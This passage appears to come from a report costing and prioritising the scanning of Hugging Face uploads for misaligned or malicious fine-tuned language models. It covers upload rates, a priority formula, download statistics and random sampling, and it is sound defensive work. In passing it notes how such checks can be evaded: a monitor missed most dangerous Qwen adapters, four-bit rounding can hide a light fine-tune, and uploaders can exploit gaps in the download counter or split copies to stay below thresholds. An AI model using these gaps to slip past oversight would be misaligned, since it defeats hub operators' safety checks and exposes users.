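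A score that compares an upload with 400 harmless fine-tunes of the same base model could cost much more. Training 400 fine-tunes for each of 200 base models would take 80,000 GPU-hours, or $236,000. For popular base models, the hub can use existing uploads instead. A few of these uploads may be misaligned, but this will hardly change the percentages if the share is near 1 in 1,000. Less popular base models may not have enough fine-tunes for this.

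### How many new models arrive each day

The backlog only has to be scanned once, but new models keep arriving, and published estimates of the upload rate differ. According to Cisco, the hub gains a model every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. At that rate, it would add a million models in under three months.

Counts with known dates show much slower growth. Between Wu and colleagues' count on 28 February 2026 and Düzgün's on 26 November, the hub gained 603,880 public model repositories in 271 days, or about 2,230 a day (one every 39 seconds). If the 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* date from the middle of 2025, the average since then has been similar, at about 2,750 a day.

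Cisco's figure may include private models. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast with users creating new AI repositories* quotes an older statement from the hub's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that users create a repository every ten seconds, counting models, datasets and apps. Delangue also said the hub had nearly as many private models as public ones. The figure of 2,230 uploads a day comes from the difference between two counts, so it leaves out models uploaded and deleted in between, and the true number is somewhat higher.

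If a third of the new repositories hold language models, the hub would need to check about 740 a day. Running the prompts and wiping the machines would take 17 GPU-hours a day, so one H100 could handle nearly all of the work, with a larger server for the biggest models. This would cost about $18,000 a year. Adding weight checks, graded answers for flagged models and human review would bring the annual cost to about $38,000. Assuming 100 new base models a year, reference material for them would add $53,000, for a total of roughly $92,000.

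Owners also replace the weights in existing repositories. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned about 3.2 versions per repository. If every version had new weights, the annual cost would be about $175,000, but many may have changed only a model card or a settings file.

Growth in file sizes could raise scanning costs faster than growth in the number of uploads. In the five months when the hub's storage doubled, the number of model repositories grew by only about 14%. If models were doubling in size every five months, a typical upload would cost about five times as much to read after a year. Datasets may account for much of the storage growth, though, and a hub can easily measure this from its own records.

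### What matters most in the estimate

A sensible plan for the backlog would run both internal checks on every language model, give the long graded test to the models they flag, and have people review what remains. If the two internal checks together flag about 25,100 models, the costs are:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Weight check on 1.1 million models | $3,500 |
| Forward-pass check on the same models | $73,000 |
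| Reference material for 200 base models | $107,000 |
| Long graded test on 25,100 models | $39,000 |
| Human review of 1,330 models | $40,000 |
| Total | $262,000 |

Just over half of the total is people's time. The next table multiplies one input by ten and leaves the rest unchanged.

| What becomes ten times larger | New total |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompts | $269,000 |
| Time to load each gigabyte | $430,000 |
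| Share of models that are misaligned | $490,000 |
| Time to review each flag | $620,000 |
| Time to wipe a machine | $790,000 |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $1.0 million |
| Number of base models | $1.2 million |
| False positive rates of both stages | $2.2 million |

Longer prompts barely affect the total cost, so the hub should use them wherever they improve accuracy. The false positive rate affects the total more than any other input, because each false alarm requires grading and then perhaps a reviewer's time. A tenfold increase in that rate would mean flagging 22% of harmless models, which is plausible given that Hurtado's statistic flagged 11%. A tenfold rise in GPU prices is much less likely, because the most expensive H100 in the earlier table costs only about four times the price used here.

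These totals leave out the cost of the engineers who would build and run the system. Three engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $600,000 a year, more than twice as much as scanning the whole backlog. A hub could cut the other costs by checking the most important uploads first, but it would still need most of the engineering.

### Who would pay

Hugging Face could pay for the checks itself or charge for some of them. Keeping a 14 GB model in its paid public storage costs 17 cents a month, nearly three times the one-time cost of running the prompts on it. Owners of private models might pay for a check before they publish. Charging everyone would be harder to justify, because many uploaders are volunteers. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025.

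A security company might also pay for the check. Cisco provides the hub's malware scanning. It also inspects models on the hub itself and uses what it finds in products that let companies block risky models. A misalignment score could be useful to the same customers. But a company that pays for the check would have a commercial reason to keep the best results for its own products, so the hub would need an agreement about what stays public.

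The largest possible source of money is Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion in cash goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in shares is set aside to keep employees, according to a summary of the company's filing (secwatch.observer, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027*, 2026). The purchase is not final. Stan (*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026) writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether it would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Hess (*Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, 2026) reports that an older, separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia's wider business is continuing. On 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes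 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

Nvidia could easily afford the checks. The $262,000 cost of scanning the backlog is about 0.002% of the purchase price, and Nvidia makes the GPUs. Huang wrote that the company could help improve the hub's "safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment capabilities", but did not promise to scan uploads for misalignment. Nvidia may also have a business reason to scan them, since it warns in its filing that governments could restrict open models, which could affect the platform.

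Nvidia would have a conflict of interest, however, because it would be paying for a check of its own models and its competitors'. It describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there. Letting outside researchers choose the reference directions would reduce the conflict at almost no extra cost.

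## Which uploads to check first

Quick checks on every language model would take about ten days with 100 GPUs, and following up the flags would take people much longer. A hub therefore has to decide which uploads come first. A reasonable rule is to start where a dollar of checking is likely to protect the most people:

priority = (U × p × c) / k

The expected number of people protected per dollar is U × p × c / k, assuming that the hub acts on what it finds. U is the number of people likely to use the upload from now on, and p is the chance, before any check, that the upload is misaligned. c is the chance that the check catches a misaligned upload, and k is the cost of the check in dollars.

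The cost of checking a model, k, should include following up on flagged models. Running prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model on a freshly wiped machine costs about 6 cents. If the check flags 2.2% of harmless models, grading and reviewing those false alarms adds about 5 cents per model checked, so k is about 11 cents.

### Three invented uploads

| | Popular fine-tune | New adapter | Parent of many derivatives |
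|---|---|---|---|
| People who will use it directly | 20,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| People who will use its derivatives | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| U | 20,000 | 30 | 21,000 |
| p | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| c | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| k | $0.11 | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| Priority | 155 | 0.6 | 162 |

The parent's U is based on the assumption that half of its derivatives' users would get a model that inherited the problem. A quantized copy probably keeps most of its parent's behavior, but further fine-tuning can remove some of it. The parent comes first when the hub includes its derivatives, but its priority would be about 8 if the hub counted only direct users.

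The adapter gets only a weight check, which takes almost no work apart from the follow-up. Its prior probability of being misaligned is twice as high because it comes from an unknown account with an empty model card, but this makes little difference with only 30 users. To be as high a priority as the popular fine-tune, it would need about a one in two chance of being misaligned.

The order will usually depend on U, because U ranges from a handful of people to millions and nobody has good estimates of p. Han and Takahashi's scores for public fine-tunes suggest that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to p. CyberXP_Agent, a Llama-3.2-1B derivative for cybersecurity work, was 16 points safer than the official model on tests of help with cyberattacks, and only 2 points less safe on general harmful requests.

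The rule would also neglect base models on which the monitor works poorly. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 94.5% of dangerous adapters for Qwen2.5-14B until they trained it on that model's own fine-tunes. A c that low would put every Qwen2.5-14B derivative at the bottom of the queue, however many people used it. The hub should therefore leave c out when deciding which base models need better reference material.

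Priorities also change after a check. If a model with a prior of 1 in 1,000 passes a check that catches 85% of misaligned models, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1 in 6,500. Its priority for a second, similar check falls by the same factor, and other models move ahead of it.

### How concentrated downloads are

According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in the summer of 2026, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories.

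The share of models with almost no downloads is uncertain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads by August 2025, so 55% had fewer. The newer figure implies that only about 426,000 had reached 200 a year later. Lifetime downloads shouldn't fall, so the two figures must have been counted differently.

Estimates for the most downloaded models also conflict. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the same percentage for 2,875 models that were each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since 2020. The 200 in the spring report is probably a mistake for 2,875.

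Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The table gives download shares from that paper, except for the top 1,000 share, which is interpolated. It also includes rough estimates for the whole hub.

| Most downloaded models | Share of downloads within the top 3,000 | Estimated share of all downloads |
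|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.8% | 20–24% |
| 100 | 53.4% | 44–51% |
| 1,000 | About 88% | 72–84% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 82–95% |
| 10,000 | | 91–97% |

The lower estimates assume that downloads fall between 3,000th and 44,000th place at the same rate as between 100th and 3,000th. The higher ones assume a steeper fall, with everything outside the top 3,000 getting only 5% of downloads. Both mix a 30-day snapshot with counts over longer periods.

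On these assumptions, scanning the top 1% of repositories (about 33,000) would cover roughly 98% of downloads. Running the prompts would cost about $2,000 even if every one of these repositories held a language model with 7 billion parameters.

A hub that ranked all uploads by downloads would begin with models that can't be emergently misaligned. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers for search engines and cannot write a sentence. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report, gives it 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. By comparison, Lambert and Brand counted just over 3 billion downloads for about 1,500 prominent language models between November 2023 and March 2026.

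A hub should rank language models separately, then remove the official releases. Most of Lambert and Brand's 1,500 models are official releases, which a scanner needs as references for judging the derivatives other people make from them. There doesn't seem to be a published ranking of derivatives alone. If downloads of derivatives are somewhat less concentrated than downloads overall, the top 1% of language models, about 11,000, might still cover 90% of their use, but this is a guess.

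Some heavily downloaded derivatives take much less work to check. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old went to three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models in convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community). For the repackaged language models, the hub can check the original once and then confirm that each copy matches it, although rounding a copy to four bits can hide a light fine-tune.

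The models people use also take fairly little compute to check. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### What a download count measures

A download count measures requests for files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, in a 2024 version, explains that because a repository may hold many files, the hub normally counts requests for just one of them, such as the configuration file. It counts every request for that file, even one that retrieves only information about the file. For GGUF models, the hub counts requests for every file, so a person who downloads a whole repository with ten quantized versions adds ten downloads.

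Software makes many of these requests. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, loads a small, old Meta model called OPT-125M every time its automatic tests run, although hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. Of the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore counts only downloads from a model's first year, before automatic requests far outnumber the rest. It also counts each user at most once a day for each model, using data that the hub doesn't publish.

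Hugging Face could do the same for a scanning queue. Its ordinary download figures can count the same user more than once, according to its *Publisher Analytics* documentation, but the company also offers some paying customers anonymized logs of individual requests. It could use such logs to estimate how many different people and organizations downloaded a model. It would still have to decide how to treat AI agents, which now search for and download models. In July, nearly a quarter of agent traffic came from tools that Hugging Face had not yet identified.

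Download counts also miss a lot of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Cloud services keep their own copies, and people also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. A model's count also excludes downloads of its quantized copies, which can be numerous. 华尔街见闻 puts downloads of Qwen models in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies, at 39.6 million a month. The hub should add the downloads of all known copies when it estimates U.

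The download counter sometimes fails. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader reported that downloads by direct link and through Hugging Face's own Python library did not register, while downloads of an unrelated dummy configuration file did. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports all-time totals that fell from one day to the next. An uploader who wanted to stay unnoticed might be able to exploit such gaps, so the hub should base its queue on how often it serves the weight files.

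Delay is a harder problem, because a new upload has no download history. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a coding model, Ornith-1.0-35B, that came out on 21 June and had 1.14 million downloads by the middle of July. At that average rate of about 45,000 a day, a model passes 10,000 downloads in under six hours. If the hub re-sorted its queue only once a month, most of a model's early users could download it before it was checked.

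### Other signs that people use a model

Several other signals can show that a model is reaching people, and some appear before its download count is useful.

| Signal | What it suggests | Public through the hub's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | A company runs the model for customers | Which companies, but not how much traffic |
| Demo apps | People use the model without downloading it | Which apps, but not how many people use them |
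| Derivatives | Its behavior may spread to other models | Yes, from uploaders' tags |
| Likes | People have noticed it | Yes |
| Trending score | People are noticing it now | Yes |
| OpenRouter traffic | Customers are sending it text | No, but OpenRouter publishes rankings |

Hosted inference, where a company runs a model and customers send it text over the internet, is probably the strongest sign of real use. Somebody has decided the model is worth paying to run, and the company may serve thousands of users from a single download. The hub passes some of this traffic to the hosting companies, so it could measure that part without asking them.

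Demo apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, have a similar effect on a smaller scale. An app loads a model when it starts and then serves any number of visitors, who may never see the model card. The hub now has 1.5 million Spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Many are probably idle, so visits would be a better signal than the number of apps.

A misaligned parent can pass its behavior on to its derivatives, so the number of derivatives matters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces one family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1. The original had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, and one had far more than the other. Checking that fine-tune early would have covered a large part of the family. The largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly,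 then leveled off, so the best time to check a parent is when its derivatives start to multiply.

Derivative counts are easy to inflate because uploaders set the tags that identify a model's parent. Lambert and Brand found a spike in June 2024 that was mostly spam, even after they dropped derivatives with five downloads or fewer. Their count leaves out GGUF copies, but a hub estimating exposure should include them because people who run those copies get the parent model's behavior.

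Likes measure attention, which has little to do with downloads. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi-K3, a very large Chinese language model. The mismatch also appears among new releases. Tencent's Hy3 had 807 likes and 11,800 downloads two weeks after its release, while Ornith had half as many likes and nearly a hundred times as many downloads.

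Hugging Face uses a trending score to rank models on its website. A high score can put a new model in front of many people, so it is a good reason to check an upload sooner, even if few people have downloaded it yet.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, publishes how much text each model processes. This is direct evidence of use, but its customers are an unusual group. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected the data as a general measure because OpenRouter offers a limited selection of models and its figures overrepresent those that customers can't reach elsewhere. The monthly data that Lambert and Brand used covers only the top ten open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of open-model traffic and Xiaomi had 27%, although Qwen led by far in downloads. Meta had fallen out of the top ten, yet 11% of new derivatives the next month were based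 on its Llama models. A community fine-tune with a few thousand users would almost never appear in this data.

To decide how much weight each signal deserves, the hub could take the models uploaded in one month of 2025, record their signals one day and one week after upload, and see which signals best predicted how many people used each model over the following year.

### What a popularity ranking would miss

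Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hub's 1.1 million language models is misaligned, regardless of popularity. That makes 1,100 misaligned models, of which about 11 would be among the most popular 1%. Scanning only that 1% might cover most usage, but it would miss about 99% of the misaligned models.

Misaligned models are probably rarer among popular ones, so the scan would find even fewer. Thousands of users have had a chance to notice something wrong and complain, and a malicious uploader doesn't need to compete with famous models. The five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 had 2,428 downloads in total a day after Malspark's scan, or fewer than 500 each on average, which was probably too few to put any of them in the top 1%.

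A small audience can also matter more than its size suggests, because one of those 500 downloads might be by a company that lets the model run commands or answer patients' questions. The rule treats every user alike because the hub can't see what people do with a model. The hub could raise U for models advertised for medicine, finance or use as agents, though uploaders can avoid this by not mentioning those uses.

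### Quick checks for all, deeper checks for some

The obvious remedy is to run a quick check on every new language model. About 740 arrive each day, and the machine time for both internal checks would cost roughly $50 a day. Hubs would then use the ranking rule mainly to choose which models get long graded tests and reviewers' time, which are scarcer.

The hub can give a model more scrutiny as its audience grows. Repeating the same check on the same weights would give the same result, so each threshold should trigger a different or deeper one:

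| Trigger | What the hub does |
|---|---|
| Upload, or any change to the weights | Weight check and forward-pass check |
| 200 downloads | Forward-pass check with more varied prompts |
| 10,000 downloads, or 20 derivatives | Long graded test |
| 1 million downloads | A person reads a sample of the answers |

These thresholds are illustrative. If a third of the 44,000 most downloaded repositories hold language models, giving the long graded test to all of them would cost about $23,000, assuming each costs as much to test as a 7-billion-parameter model. The hub should add up downloads across identical copies, so an uploader can't stay below a threshold by publishing the same weights under ten names. It should also update the totals at least hourly, given how quickly Ornith spread.

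### Random samples

To measure how common misalignment is, the hub has to pick models at random and give each one the long graded test, whatever its quick checks found. The quick checks make too many mistakes to give a reliable estimate, and the models selected by the thresholds are not typical of all uploads.

Grading a sample of 10,000 language models would cost about $15,000, plus the time to review suspicious answers. If 10 turned out to be misaligned, the estimated share would be 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The test can miss misalignment, so this would be a low estimate of the true share.

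The hub could also sample popular and obscure models separately. Suppose it tests 1,000 from each of three groups:

| Group | Share of models | Misaligned models found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 downloads | 85.6% | 2 |
| In between | 12.9% | 1 |
| Top 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 |

Weighting each result by its group's share of the hub gives 0.856 × 0.002 + 0.129 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0 = 0.0018, or about 1 in 540 models. Dividing 3 by 3,000 would give a lower rate, 1 in 1,000, because popular models make up a much larger share of the sample than of the hub.

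The share of downloads that go to misaligned models depends almost entirely on the top group, which receives 99.2% of downloads. Finding no misaligned models in a sample of 1,000 from that group is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so as many as 3 in 1,000 downloads could still be of misaligned models. Sampling less popular models would not narrow that range, so the hub should test every language model in the top group and randomly sample the rest.

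Sampling should continue after the first survey, because base models and training methods change. Testing 300 new language models a month would cost about $450. Results for different base models and kinds of fine-tune would gradually replace the guesses for p in the ranking rule. Continued sampling would also create some chance of a full test for a harmful model that its uploader kept obscure.
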